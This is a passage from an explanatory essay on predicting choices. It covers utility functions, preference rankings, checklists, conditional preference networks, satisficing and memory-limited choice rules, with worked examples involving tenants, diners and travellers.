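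But if the price of A rises to 9 while her budget stays at 10, A is worth only 1.33 per unit of money to her, so she buys B and C. The observer's function still gives A a value of 20, so he predicts that she buys A. No other utility function over these purchases would have helped. She chose A when it cost 6 and B and C when A cost 9, although she could afford either option both times. This breaks the weak axiom, and the theorem applies only to purchases that fit some utility function.

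Even when the purchases are consistent, the theorem guarantees only that an easy function fits those the observer has seen. A hard function may fit them equally well and predict a different next purchase. Echenique and colleagues considered a set of observed purchases, while Camara considered what an agent would choose in every situation it might face. He also studied choices under risk rather than ordinary shopping.

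Given the theorem, an observer can't reject utility functions just because the consumer's problem looks too hard to solve, since a utility function that is easier to maximize may fit everything she has bought.

### Options that never come to mind

An agent can't choose an action it hasn't thought of, however much it would like the result. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of John, who spends slightly over $3 every morning on a coffee and a newspaper, then takes public transport to work. He dislikes public transport and knows that he could finance a small car for $99 a month, but thinks he can't afford it. His friend Mary points out that he could if he gave up the coffee and newspaper, and John buys the car.

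Mary didn't tell John anything new about cars or prices. He had just never considered giving up coffee for a car. Before the conversation, an observer who calculated the best use of John's money would have wrongly predicted that he would choose the car. An observer who knew which options John was considering could have predicted the coffee before the conversation and the car after it.

Knowing which options an agent considers can be more useful than knowing how it ranks them. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, considers three of them at random and plays the best of those. An observer who knows exactly how she ranks the moves, but not which three she is considering, should predict the best of the 30, and will be right 10% of the time. An observer who knows the three moves but nothing about her ranking can guess between them and be right a third of the time. If she considers ten moves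 instead, the first observer is right a third of the time and the second only 10%. Good players are more likely than chance to consider the best move, so the first observer would be right more often with them.

Gilboa and colleagues think that maximising utility describes a graduate student living on $25,000 a year better than it describes the same person after she becomes an assistant professor. Once the student has paid for housing and food, she has so little money left that she can compare most of her options. When she is a professor, she can afford too many things to consider them all.

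Gilboa and colleagues also expect households to copy one another, because a better way to spend money is hard to find but easy to recognise. If a household hadn't thought of something, seeing one neighbour do it should be enough to make it copy. If it copies to fit in, or because it doubts whether the thing is any good, the number of neighbours doing it should matter. An observer could use this difference to work out why a household copies, though Gilboa and colleagues don't test this on data.

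People can also make the problem smaller by dividing their money into separate budgets, such as food, clothes and presents. Someone might then refuse to buy a scarf for herself but buy the same scarf as a birthday present. An observer who knows how she divides her money could predict both decisions.

### Valuing events instead of whole worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the researcher Abram Demski rejects a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a rational agent must have a utility function that assigns a number to each complete physical description of the universe, and a computer could calculate that number as accurately as we like. If the agent cares about beauty, calculating its utility would require identifying beauty in a description of particles.

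Demski shows that some simple preferences don't meet this requirement. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. We can describe each possible world by a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent pushes the button and 0s on all other days. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it reaches the 1. But it can't output −10, however many 0s it has read, because the next digit might be a 1. So no program can compute this utility function for every world.

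Demski proposes assigning utilities to events instead of worlds, an approach he takes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. An event can be anything the agent can think about, such as "I push the button tomorrow", and it doesn't have to specify everything else that happens. If an event can happen in two ways, its utility must be the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. For example, if arriving on time by motorway is worth 8, arriving on time by country lanes is worth 6, and the two are equally likely, then arriving on time is worth 7.

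This lets the agent assess its situation without knowing whether it will ever push the button. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pushing it, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day, and so on. At first, its expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a push, the chance that it will ever push the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to −3.3. After a second day without a push, the chance is 1/5 and the expected utility is −6. The agent can calculate each of these numbers, and it would do best to push the button immediately.

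An observer can work with events too. To predict the commuter, he valued "arrives by nine" without describing the rest of her day.

One reviewer of Demski's post doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions, and argued that switching to events doesn't always make the calculation possible. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button only if the program eventually stops. No program can calculate the probability of this event to any desired accuracy, so the expected utility is uncomputable too. Demski acknowledges that even computable expected utilities can be extremely difficult to calculate if the agent's beliefs are complicated.

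## Which shorter descriptions of preference predict the same choices?

An observer who knows how an agent ranks its options can often predict its choices without any utilities. Suppose a tenant ranks eight flats, from H, her favourite, down to A. An offer could include any two or more of them, so there are 247 possible offers. The observer can predict her choice from any offer by finding the highest-ranked flat in it. A utility function that fits the ranking gives the same 247 predictions.

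The ranking of the eight flats takes 24 bits, three to identify each flat. Their utilities, stored as 32-bit numbers, take 256 bits. The extra bits record how much better one flat is than another, which doesn't affect which one she picks.

The extra bits matter if she has to choose between gambles, as the walker with the umbrella did, or if she sometimes makes mistakes and the observer wants to know how often. Under the maximum-entropy formula with β equal to 1, she picks the better of two flats 73% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. From the ranking alone, the observer can predict only that she picks the better one more than half the time.

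Strengths of preference can also save work when options are combinations. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and cake to fruit, whatever she has with them. The observer can predict that she will choose tea and cake over coffee and fruit, but not whether she will choose tea and fruit over coffee and cake. If he asked her to rank all four combinations, he wouldn't need strengths. But with 20 such pairs, 20 weights might replace a very long ranking, as they did for the car's 20 features.

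### Choosing by checklist

The tenant may never have ranked the flats. Perhaps she just asks whether a flat is near the station, then whether it has a balcony, then whether it has a bath. Like the car buyer, she uses the answers to discard options one feature at a time.

Mandler and colleagues define a property as the set of options that have it, and a checklist as a sequence of properties. If S is the set of options on offer, the agent starts with M₀ = S. After the property in position i,

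Mᵢ = the options in Mᵢ₋₁ that have property i, if there are any

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The agent chooses whatever is left once no later property would eliminate anything. Here are the eight flats, with 4 points for the station, 2 for a balcony and 1 for a bath:

| Flat | Near station | Balcony | Bath | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| G | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| F | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
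| E | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| C | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| B | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| A | No | No | No | 0 |

Suppose the agent offers her B, D, E and F. The first question eliminates B and D. Neither E nor F has a balcony, so both remain after the second question, and the third eliminates E. She takes F, which also has the most points.

As on the car lot, the points predict her choices because each property outweighs all the later ones together. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 would also work, but with weights of 3, 2 and 1, D and E would both score 3, and the observer couldn't predict that she takes E.

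The tenant can also refuse every flat. To include this choice, the observer treats "keep looking" as another option that counts as near the station but lacks the other two properties, and adds a final question, "Is it a flat?" If no flat on offer is near the station, the first question eliminates them all and she keeps looking. If at least one is, a later question eliminates "keep looking".

### Why checklists and rankings make the same predictions

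Mandler and colleagues prove that a choice function has an extended checklist exactly when it maximises a preference relation. An extended checklist can continue past an infinite sequence of questions.

A checklist can be turned into a ranking. Each option's answers form a row of yeses and noes, in checklist order. One option ranks above another if it has the yes at the first place where their rows differ, and options with identical rows rank equally. The checklist leaves exactly the highest-ranked options on offer. A highest-ranked option x could be eliminated only if another surviving option had a property x lacks. But that option would have matched x on every earlier property, so it would rank above x, which is impossible. Any option ranked below x is eliminated, at the latest, by the first property on which they differ, because x has that property and the other option lacks it.

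A checklist can reproduce the choices of a ranking if it includes the property "at least as good as x" for each option x. The best option on offer is never eliminated, because if any option has one of these properties, so does the best one. The agent eliminates everything worse when it reaches the property "at least as good as the best option on offer". It can check the properties in any order. The tenant could ask whether a flat is at least as good as C before asking whether it is at least as good as G, and still end up with the best flat.

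This second half is less useful if the agent has infinitely many levels of preference, because there may be too many questions to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and nobody could work through such a list. Mandler and colleagues prove that choices made with an ordinary checklist, whose questions can be numbered this way and which settles every choice in finitely many steps, always fit a utility function. The ranking of the points of a square that has no utility function therefore has no ordinary checklist either.

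An infinite checklist needs slightly different points. If the properties are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an option with only the first property ties with an option that has every property except the first, at 1/2 each. But the checklist user prefers the first option. Mandler and colleagues use 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, which gives the first option 1/3 and the second 1/6.

Someone who uses a checklist can still make trade-offs, even though no number of later properties can outweigh an earlier one, because she can return to the same feature with a different cut-off. Suppose a car buyer asks whether a car costs less than £30,000, then whether it has more than 200 horsepower, then whether it costs less than £20,000. She chooses a £25,000 car with 220 horsepower over an £18,000 car with 150, so she pays £7,000 for the extra power. But she chooses the £18,000 car over a £35,000 car with 300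 horsepower. With more and closer cut-offs, her choices can come as near as we like to those of someone who trades money against power smoothly.

The theorem doesn't cover every simple way of choosing. For example, if the tenant took the first acceptable flat she saw, her choice could depend on the order of the viewings, and no fixed ranking of the flats would fit her choices.

### A million levels from twenty questions

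The tenant's three questions separate eight levels of preference. Each further question could split every level in two, so twenty questions can separate 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 levels.

Mandler and colleagues prove that an agent with n levels always has a checklist of k properties, where k is the smallest whole number for which 2ᵏ is at least n. If the agent might face any pair of options, no shorter checklist is enough. Fewer properties would give fewer than n possible rows of answers, so two options from different levels would have the same row, and the checklist couldn't determine the choice between them.

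A badly designed checklist can be much longer. The tenant could ask whether a flat is H, then whether it is G, and so on, which would take seven questions for eight flats and 999,999 for a million levels. The short checklist works like a search that halves the possibilities at each step, except that its questions are fixed in advance instead of depending on the previous answer. The same balcony question separates H and G from F and E if any flat near the station is left, and D and C from B and A if not.

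The economist Herbert Simon argued that maximising utility could require more computation than a decision maker can manage. Mandler and colleagues reply that checklists are a "fast and frugal" way to maximise it. If so, an observer could predict choices across a million levels of preference by asking 20 yes-or-no questions about each option.

### How long is a property?

20 is the number of questions, and it doesn't include the work of stating or answering them. Mandler and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows three steps to decide whether to give a child with pneumonia a certain antibiotic: don't prescribe it if the fever has lasted less than two days, don't prescribe it if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribe it. We can shorten this checklist to one question, which is whether an option is the right treatment for that child according to the three steps. But the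 doctor has to know all three steps to answer it.

It can be hard to find out whether any available option has a property, even if the property is short to describe. The consumer who wanted gadgets that together covered every function had only two levels of preference, so her checklist contains only that property. But to carry out the elimination, she has to find out whether any affordable basket has it, a problem that Gilboa and colleagues proved to be NP-complete.

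The tenant's properties have short descriptions because "near the station" describes half the flats in a few words. If her ranking followed no pattern, she would still have a checklist with three properties, but the observer might have to describe each property by listing the flats that have it. That takes one bit per flat for each property, or 24 bits in total. This is no shorter than the ranking itself, because it is the ranking with each flat's position written as a three-digit binary number, and each property supplies one of the digits. For example, H is 111, which is 7, and E is 100, which is 4.

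For a million items, each of the 20 properties might take a million bits, making 20 million altogether. No format could do much better for an arbitrary ranking. There are

N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 2 × 1

ways to rank N items without ties. With b bits, an observer can write only 2ᵇ different descriptions, so to have one for every ranking he needs at least log₂(N!) bits. Eight flats have 40,320 possible rankings, which takes 16 bits, because 15 bits give only 32,768 descriptions. For large N, the minimum is about N log₂ N − 1.44N bits, as *Succinct Representations of Permutations and Functions* (2011) states. For a million items this comes to about 18.5 million bits, so the 20 properties are only 8% longer than they have to be.

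A format can still give some rankings short descriptions. The order 1, 6, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4, 9, 5, 10 alternates the numbers 1 to 5 with the numbers 6 to 10, so it can be described briefly even though it looks irregular. Barbay and Navarro (2009), in *Compressed Representations of Permutations, and Applications*, describe several formats that use patterns like this. A format that shortens the descriptions of some rankings lengthens those of others. In any format, fewer than one ranking in 500 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than log₂(N!), because there are too few short descriptions.

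The same limit applies to utility functions. Twenty weights stored at 32 bits each take 640 bits, so they can represent at most 2⁶⁴⁰ of the roughly 2 to the power of 18.5 million possible rankings of a million cars. The weights are short because they rule out almost every ranking in advance. This is an advantage if the buyer's ranking is among those that remain. Many real preferences probably do have patterns that a short description can capture, since people have to remember and apply them.

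An observer can shorten the description much further if he accepts a few errors. Suppose each of the million items is available half the time, independently of the others. At least one of the agent's top 20 items is then available in all but about one offer in a million, so a ranked list of those 20, which takes about 400 bits, predicts almost every choice. But if the agent always chooses between two items picked at random, the list helps with only about one choice in 25,000. How much of the ranking the observer needs therefore depends on the offers he expects the agent to face.

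### Preferences that depend on other choices

Many people's preferences about one feature depend on another, and neither fixed weights nor a simple list of features captures this well. A diner might prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish, so the observer can't say which wine she prefers until he knows what she is eating.

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, represent such preferences with a conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each feature of an outcome, the observer lists the other features that affect the agent's preference about it, then states what the agent prefers in each case. Suppose our diner's preferences are:

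- She prefers meat to fish.
- With meat she prefers red wine, and with fish she prefers white.
- With red wine she prefers cheese for dessert, and with white wine she prefers fruit.

Each statement applies only if everything else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square table of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

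These preferences almost completely determine how the diner ranks the eight possible dinners. The table shows two sets of points that fit these preferences. Both give points for meat, for a wine that suits the main course and for a dessert that suits the wine.

| Main course | Wine | Dessert | Points with weights 4, 2, 1 | Points with weights 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Red | Cheese | 7 | 9 |
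| Meat | Red | Fruit | 6 | 7 |
| Meat | White | Fruit | 5 | 6 |
| Meat | White | Cheese | 4 | 4 |
| Fish | White | Fruit | 3 | 5 |
| Fish | White | Cheese | 2 | 3 |
| Fish | Red | Cheese | 1 | 2 |
| Fish | Red | Fruit | 0 | 0 |

The two sets of weights give different preferences for only one of the 28 pairs of dinners. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, she prefers meat with white wine and cheese to fish with white wine and fruit. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, she prefers the fish. The network doesn't rank these two dinners, because one has the better main course and the other has the better-matched wine and dessert. Each utility function predicts a choice that the network leaves open, but the observer would have to see her make that choice to know which function is right.

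The network also makes predictions he might not expect. For example, it ranks meat with white wine above fish with white wine, even though white wine suits the fish. This follows from the first statement, that she prefers meat when everything else, including the wine, is the same. If she would choose fish whenever the wine is white, that statement is false and the network will predict her choice wrongly.

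A network is short when the preference about each feature depends on few others. If an option has 20 yes-or-no features, and the preference about each depends on at most two others, the observer needs at most four entries per feature, or 80 in all, plus about 200 bits to list which features each one depends on. But if the preference about one feature depends on all 19 others, that feature alone needs 524,288 entries.

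### Finding the best dinner and comparing two

If the network has no cycles, meaning that no feature depends on itself through a chain of other features, the observer can find the best outcome in one pass. He starts with a feature that doesn't depend on any others, gives it the preferred value, and moves on to the features that depend on it. The diner chooses meat, which leads her to choose red wine and then cheese. If the restaurant has run out of red wine, he fixes the wine as white and goes through the network again. She still chooses meat, but now she chooses fruit instead of cheese. Each pass takes one step per feature, so he never has to rank the dinners.

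Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that used this method to display medical records. One example had six parts, including a CT scan, X-rays and a doctor's notes, which the system could show in 432 combinations. The doctor's preference for how to show the CT scan didn't depend on the other parts, but the preference for each of the others depended on how one or two other parts were shown. When a reader zoomed in on the scan, the system kept that choice fixed and worked out the best way to show everything else.

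This method works if the restaurant limits single features, such as the wine. If it offers a few set menus, the observer has to compare whole dinners. To show that the diner prefers one dinner to another, he looks for a series of single changes, each an improvement to her, that leads from the worse dinner to the better one. He can get from fish, white wine and cheese to meat, white wine and fruit by changing the dessert and then the main course. But no series of improvements connects the two dinners that the network does not rank.

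With more complicated networks, the observer can make a change that keeps him from finding the answer. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a man prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't. The observer wants to know whether the man prefers a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the second outfit, the observer can change the jacket to black and then the shirt to white. Each change improves the outfit, so the man does prefer the first one. But if the observer starts by changing the trousers to black, he can't reach the first outfit, because changing them back to white would make the outfit worse.

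Boutilier and colleagues prove that if each feature has two values and depends on at most one other, the number of steps needed to compare two outcomes grows only with the square of the number of features. If features can depend on several others, the comparison can be NP-complete, even though finding the best outcome still takes one pass through the features. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove that comparison is PSPACE-complete when dependencies can form cycles, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

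These results are about proving that the agent prefers one outcome to another. Finding a ranking that merely fits a cycle-free network is much easier. Boutilier and colleagues show how to order any list of outcomes without contradicting the network, in a number of steps that grows with the number of features times the square of the number of outcomes. An observer could turn this order into a utility function by numbering the outcomes. But for any pair that the network doesn't rank, such as the two dinners, the function's prediction would be a guess.

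### What a network can't express

Some simple preferences can be represented only by a network with a cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red, fish if the wine is white, red wine if the food is meat and white wine if it is fish. The cycle arises because her food and wine preferences depend on each other. Her preferences are still consistent, with both good matches ranked above both bad ones. The cyclic network does not show whether she prefers meat with red wine or fish with white.

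Other cycles are inconsistent. Suppose she chose her food in the same way but preferred white wine with meat and red wine with fish. Starting from meat and red wine, she would change the wine to white, then the food to fish, then the wine to red, then the food back to meat. Each change would be an improvement, so no ranking or utility function over the four dinners could fit these preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking a network for such contradictions is as hard as comparing two outcomes.

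Networks without cycles can't contain these contradictions, but they can represent only a tiny share of all possible rankings. Goldsmith and colleagues note that this share shrinks exponentially for features with two values. Like the 20 weights, the networks are short because they assume a pattern.

An observer can add statements that compare options differing in several features at once. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who, if she leaves now, would rather fly to her second-choice city than drive to her first choice. The observer could settle the diner's last pair by adding that, with white wine, she prefers fish and fruit to meat and cheese. With enough of these statements he can represent any ranking, but in the worst case he has to list the outcomes pair by pair. Many questions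 about the resulting description also become at least as hard as PSPACE-complete problems.

Fargier and Mengin also discuss lexicographic preference trees, which resemble checklists whose later questions depend on the earlier answers. The traveller would rather leave now than next month, whatever the city or transport, so the first question is when each trip leaves. If both trips are next month, the second question is about transport, because she would then rather drive to any city than fly to any other. To compare two trips, the observer follows the tree to the first question on which they differ and uses the answer to tell which she prefers. This takes at most one step per feature, but it works only if each question takes priority over all the later ones.

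None of these descriptions predicts choices between gambles, which Boutilier and colleagues deliberately left out. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) lists several related networks that represent utilities or expected utilities instead. It also proposes working out some of the structure from what causes what. If the commuter cares whether her alarm clock rings only because it gets her to work on time, then she shouldn't care whether it rang once we know whether she arrived on time. An observer who knew this could ignore the alarm when comparing two mornings on which she arrived on time, but only if her preferences fit the causes as the paper says they should.

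### A utility function for one situation

An observer may not need to describe all of an agent's preferences. Suppose he wants to predict only which road the commuter takes while the bridge is closed. The motorway takes 45 minutes and the lanes take 55, and the motorway toll changes from day to day. He could use the function

utility = −(minutes) − 2.5 × (toll in pounds)

At a toll of £3, the motorway scores −52.5 and the lanes −55, so he predicts the motorway. At £5, the motorway scores −57.5, so he predicts the lanes. The function has one adjustable number and gives a prediction for every possible toll.

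The function leaves out her health, her family and almost everything else she cares about. This doesn't change the prediction if those things are equally good whichever road she takes, because adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change which is higher. The score of −52.5 isn't an estimate of how good her morning will be. The function only has to give the higher number to the road she takes on each of these mornings, even if it is wrong about every other choice in her life.

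For predicting choices, the accuracy of the utilities matters less than their order. Suppose her true utilities for the two roads are 10 and 9.9. A function that gives them 9.9 and 10 is nearly right about both but predicts the wrong road, while one that gives them 500 and 3 predicts the right one. If she used the first function to decide, she would lose only 0.1 in utility, but an observer who used it to predict her choice would be just as wrong as if the two utilities had been far apart.

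The function fails when something it leaves out starts to differ between the roads. Both roads may be equally safe in summer, but in January the lanes may be icy, and she may take the motorway at a toll of £5 or even £8. The observer can add a term for ice only if he realises that ice matters. On a Saturday she may take the lanes at any toll because she isn't in a hurry and likes the view.

He can also define the situation too narrowly. A utility function for one morning with one toll only restates in numbers his guess about which road she will take, like the wrapper that gave 1 to the predicted action. The function for the closed bridge is more useful because he can estimate its number from a few mornings and then use it to predict her choices on others.

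Utility functions for different situations can assign different values to the same item. The shopper who wouldn't buy a scarf for herself but would buy it as a present can have one function for her clothes budget and another for her presents budget. The scarf is worth less than its £20 price in the first function and more in the second. The observer can predict both decisions if he knows which budget she is using. But if she has only £20 left and has to choose between a hat for herself and a scarf for a friend, neither function covers both options. The two functions have no common scale, so he can't compare their numbers until he has seen her make a few such choices.

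## What does a utility function miss when the agent's rule is simpler than maximising?

A tenant who takes the first acceptable flat she sees doesn't have to compare it with any other. Herbert Simon built a theory on choices like this in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He found no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations that maximising requires. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory ones, worth 1, and unsatisfactory ones, worth 0, and take the first satisfactory option they find, which he called satisficing.

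Someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. She would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and payoffs of 1 for a satisfactory price and 0 for any other seem to miss that preference. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before she hears the next. Satisficing can also save a lot of work. He estimated that there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences for the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player. In each of two positions he tried, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences when he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

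### Five flights in two orders

Suppose a traveller is satisfied with any flight that costs £150 or less, and a website offers her these five:

| Departure | Price | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | £210 | 0 |
| 8.30 | £140 | 1 |
| 10.00 | £180 | 0 |
| 11.30 | £95 | 1 |
| 13.00 | £120 | 1 |

If she reads the list from the top, she takes the 8.30, but if the website reverses the list, she takes the 13.00. No fixed ranking of the flights predicts both choices, because the first requires the 8.30 to rank above the 13.00 and the second requires the reverse. A ranking by price wrongly predicts the 11.30 both times.

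An observer can use the payoffs of 1 and 0 to rule out two of the flights, but not to predict which of the other three she will pick. For that, he also has to know the order in which she reads them. Simon saw this problem in chess. A player who finds a way to force checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, so if there are two ways, the observer needs to know which one she will notice first.

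If the website always lists flights by departure time, a ranking does fit the traveller's choices. Rubinstein shows that some ranking fits any satisficer who examines options in a fixed order and takes the last one if none is satisfactory. Hers would be 8.30, 11.30, 13.00, 10.00, 7.00, which would predict her choice from any selection of these flights. But it places a £140 flight above a £95 one only because the website lists it earlier. If the website starts sorting by price, cheapest first, she will take the 11.30, and the old ranking will give the wrong prediction although nothing about her has changed. An observer who sees only the new choices might conclude that she always looks for the lowest price.

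A 1981 internal study by American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time, and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, reports these figures and explains that American could gain by listing its own flights first because it owned the main booking system. Smaller airlines accused it of doing so, and the US government eventually regulated the order of the listings.

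The figures don't by themselves show that order changed the agents' choices. If the system tended to list the most convenient flights first, maximisers would often have booked the first one too. California elections provide better evidence, because a lottery determines the order of names on the ballot. Salant cites a study of these elections which found that major-party candidates in primaries gained votes from being listed first.

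### What the agent has to remember

Salant's model measures how simple a rule is by how much the agent has to remember. She sees the options one at a time, and her state is all she remembers about the earlier ones. For each state and option, her rule specifies whether she stops and chooses or moves on, and what her next state is if she moves on. If she reaches the end of the list without stopping, she has to choose then. The complexity of a rule is the smallest number of states that can produce its choices.

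Satisficing needs only one state, "still looking". While the traveller is in it, she knows that no flight so far has been satisfactory, and nothing else about those flights affects what she does next. Salant also proves that every rule with one state is a form of satisficing.

Now suppose she wants the cheapest flight, and any of the five might be on today's list. If she sees the £95 flight, she can stop. If she sees the £120 flight first, she has to remember it, because everything after it may cost more. The same goes for the £140 and £180 flights, and each of the three needs its own state. If the £120 and £140 flights left her in the same state and the only other flight cost £210, she would know that she should go back, but not to which flight. She never has to remember the £210 flight, because any other flight is cheaper, and if the £210 flight comes last she can take it without going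 back. She therefore needs four states, one for each of the three flights she might go back to and one for having seen nothing worth remembering.

In general, maximising over n possible options takes n − 1 states. With 100 possible flights it takes 99, while satisficing still takes one.

### Why simpler rules depend on order

Salant's first main theorem is that every rule with fewer states than maximising shows order effects. For at least one pair of options, the agent's choice depends on which option comes first.

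To see why, suppose order never affects an agent's choice between two flights. Then there is at most one possible flight that she would take as soon as she saw it. If there were two, x and y, she would take x from the list x, y and y from the list y, x, so order would affect her choice.

Every other flight must put her in a different state if it comes first. Suppose two flights, *a* and *b*, put her in the same state, and she takes *a* from the list *a*, *b*. In that state, then, she takes *a* if *b* comes next and ends the list. Salant allows a list to repeat an option, so the list could also be *b*, *b*. She would then be in the same position and try to take *a*, which isn't on the list. So all the possible flights except at most one need separate states, and she needs at least *n* − 1 states.

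The theorem allows order to affect only a few choices. For the traveller who takes any flight for £150 or less, order matters in four of the ten possible pairs: the three pairs of satisfactory flights and the one pair of unsatisfactory flights. If she instead looked for the cheapest flight but didn't remember the £180 one, she would need three states rather than the four required to maximise. Order would then matter only when her list consisted of the £180 and £210 flights. A ranking by price would predict all her other choices between two flights, so an observer can't reject the ranking just because she has too few states to maximise.

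Some agents ignore the order of their options but still don't fit a ranking, such as a diner who picks the second most expensive wine. Salant proves that their rules need more states than maximising does, so the diner's rule isn't simple in Salant's sense, although it is short to state. If the diner hears the wines one at a time, he has to remember the two most expensive so far, whereas someone who wants the most expensive has to remember only one.

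### Standards that change along the list

An agent who has fewer than n − 1 states might still use them as well as possible. Salant's second main theorem describes how, assuming that each option on the list is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the list has the same chance of ending after each one. The rule with the highest expected utility for a given number of states is then to satisfice, with a standard that depends on what the agent has seen. With K states, she picks out K − 1 options worth remembering, and her standard rises when she sees one of them.

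Suppose there are 100 possible flights, which the traveller rates from 1 to 100. Each is equally likely to come next, and each flight she sees has a 20% chance of being the last. Her average results would be:

| Rule | States | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first flight | 1 | 50.5 |
| Take the first flight rated 70 or more | 1 | 69.6 |
| Use two states as well as possible | 2 | 69.8 |
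| Take the best flight on the list | 99 | 75.2 |

With a well-chosen standard and a single state, she improves on taking the first flight by more than three quarters as much as she would by maximising.

The best use of a second state is to remember the flight rated 70. Until she sees it, she takes any flight rated 71 or more. Once she has seen it, she can fall back on it, so she holds out for 82 or more. If the list ends before she finds one, she takes the better of the last flight and the one rated 70.

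Whether she chooses a flight rated 75 now depends on its place in the list. She takes it if it comes before the 70 or last on the list, and otherwise passes it over. Moving an option towards the beginning or to the very end can therefore get it chosen. Adding an option can also leave her worse off. From a list of 75 and then 40, she takes the 75. If the 70 is added at the front, she passes over the 75 and ends up with the 70. An observer using her ratings would predict the 75 both times.

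The observer can also misjudge what she values. Suppose she already has a ticket she rates at 60, and she can keep it if she finds nothing better. With one state, her best plan is to hold out for 79 or more. If she sees a flight rated 75 and then one rated 40, she keeps her ticket. The observer might conclude that she is attached to what she owns, and add more than 15 points to the ticket's utility. But she would have taken the flight rated 75 if it had been the only one on offer. Salant points out that behaviour people call a bias, such as this preference for the status quo, can be the best an agent can do with limited memory.

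He also acknowledges that the number of states leaves out other kinds of effort, such as finding the next option or working out which options are available.

### Twenty questions or a million states?

Salant's result seems to conflict with the earlier result about checklists. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to maximise over a million levels of preference, but Salant's agent would need 999,999 states to do the same.

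The checklist user goes back to the remaining flats with each new question. If there are 1,000 flats, she may need as many as 20,000 answers, but she doesn't have to remember any of the flats, because those still under consideration stay in the pile. Salant's agent sees each flat only once, so she has to remember the best one so far.

The two numbers are also in different units. An agent who remembers the twenty answers for the best flat so far stores 20 bits, which is about a million states by Salant's measure. A computer can easily store 20 bits, so the number of states is a doubtful measure of how hard maximising is for an agent that can store its memories as combinations of features.

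Safonov (2023), in *Slow and Easy*, a chapter of his doctoral dissertation, studied an agent who also sees one option at a time but can see each one repeatedly. She is browsing, in no hurry, and doesn't know what is available. She notices options at random, and in each state she asks one yes-or-no question about the option in front of her.

In a simplified version with two questions, a tenant cares most about being near the station, and then about having a balcony. When she looks at a flat, she first checks for a balcony. If there is one, she goes on to check whether the flat is near the station. If there isn't, she usually moves on to another flat, but one time in 100 she checks the location anyway. If the flat is near the station, she takes it. If it isn't, she takes it only one time in 10,000.

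| Flat | Chance that she takes it on one look |
|---|---|
| Near the station, with a balcony | 1 |
| Near the station, no balcony | 1 in 100 |
| Balcony, not near the station | 1 in 10,000 |
| Neither | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If only the middle two flats are available and she sees them equally often, she ends up with the one near the station 99% of the time, after about 200 looks on average. She can get as close to certainty as she wants by making the unlikely steps even less likely, but she will take longer.

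Safonov proves that an agent with m levels of preference needs at least log₂ m states, rounded up to a whole number, and three times as many transitions to choose almost perfectly in this way. A transition is a possible step from a state after a particular answer. An agent with a million levels needs at least 20 states and 60 transitions. As with a checklist, it needs 20 questions to tell the levels apart, each with its own state. Each state needs a usual next step for "yes" and another for "no", which makes 40 transitions. The other 20 are unlikely steps like the tenant's. At least 20 are needed because flats from different levels must depend on different combinations of unlikely steps, and 19 such steps have only 524,288 combinations.

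The agent can reach this minimum if an additive utility function based on 20 of her questions ranks the options correctly. With badly chosen questions, such as "Is it flat H?", she may need one state fewer than the number of flats. The tenant's questions fit a function that gives 2 points for the station and 1 for a balcony. She never adds up points, but an observer who does can predict nearly all her final choices, though not how long she will take.

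In Salant's model, an agent's small memory makes a utility function a poor predictor because the agent sees the list only once, but a small memory doesn't always have this effect.

### Do people economise on states?

Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether people choose simpler rules to avoid keeping track of states. Participants chose repeatedly between two options. Whichever one a participant chose first always paid 65 points. The other paid a fixed amount, equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100 points, which the participant could learn only by trying it. The task had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and each participant did 20 tasks.

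The best rule is to try the other option in the second round and go back if it gives 0 points. At that point, ten rounds remain on average. Staying with the first option is worth 650 points. Switching is worth 585, 650 or 1,000, depending on what the other option gives, for an average of 745.

This rule needs four states. In two of them, "I've just started with option 1" and "I've just started with option 2", the participant switches. In the other two, "I'm staying with option 1" and "I'm staying with option 2", she switches only if the option pays 0. If she always starts with the same option, she can drop one of the starting states and use only three. She does no worse this way, since the two options are equally good at the start.

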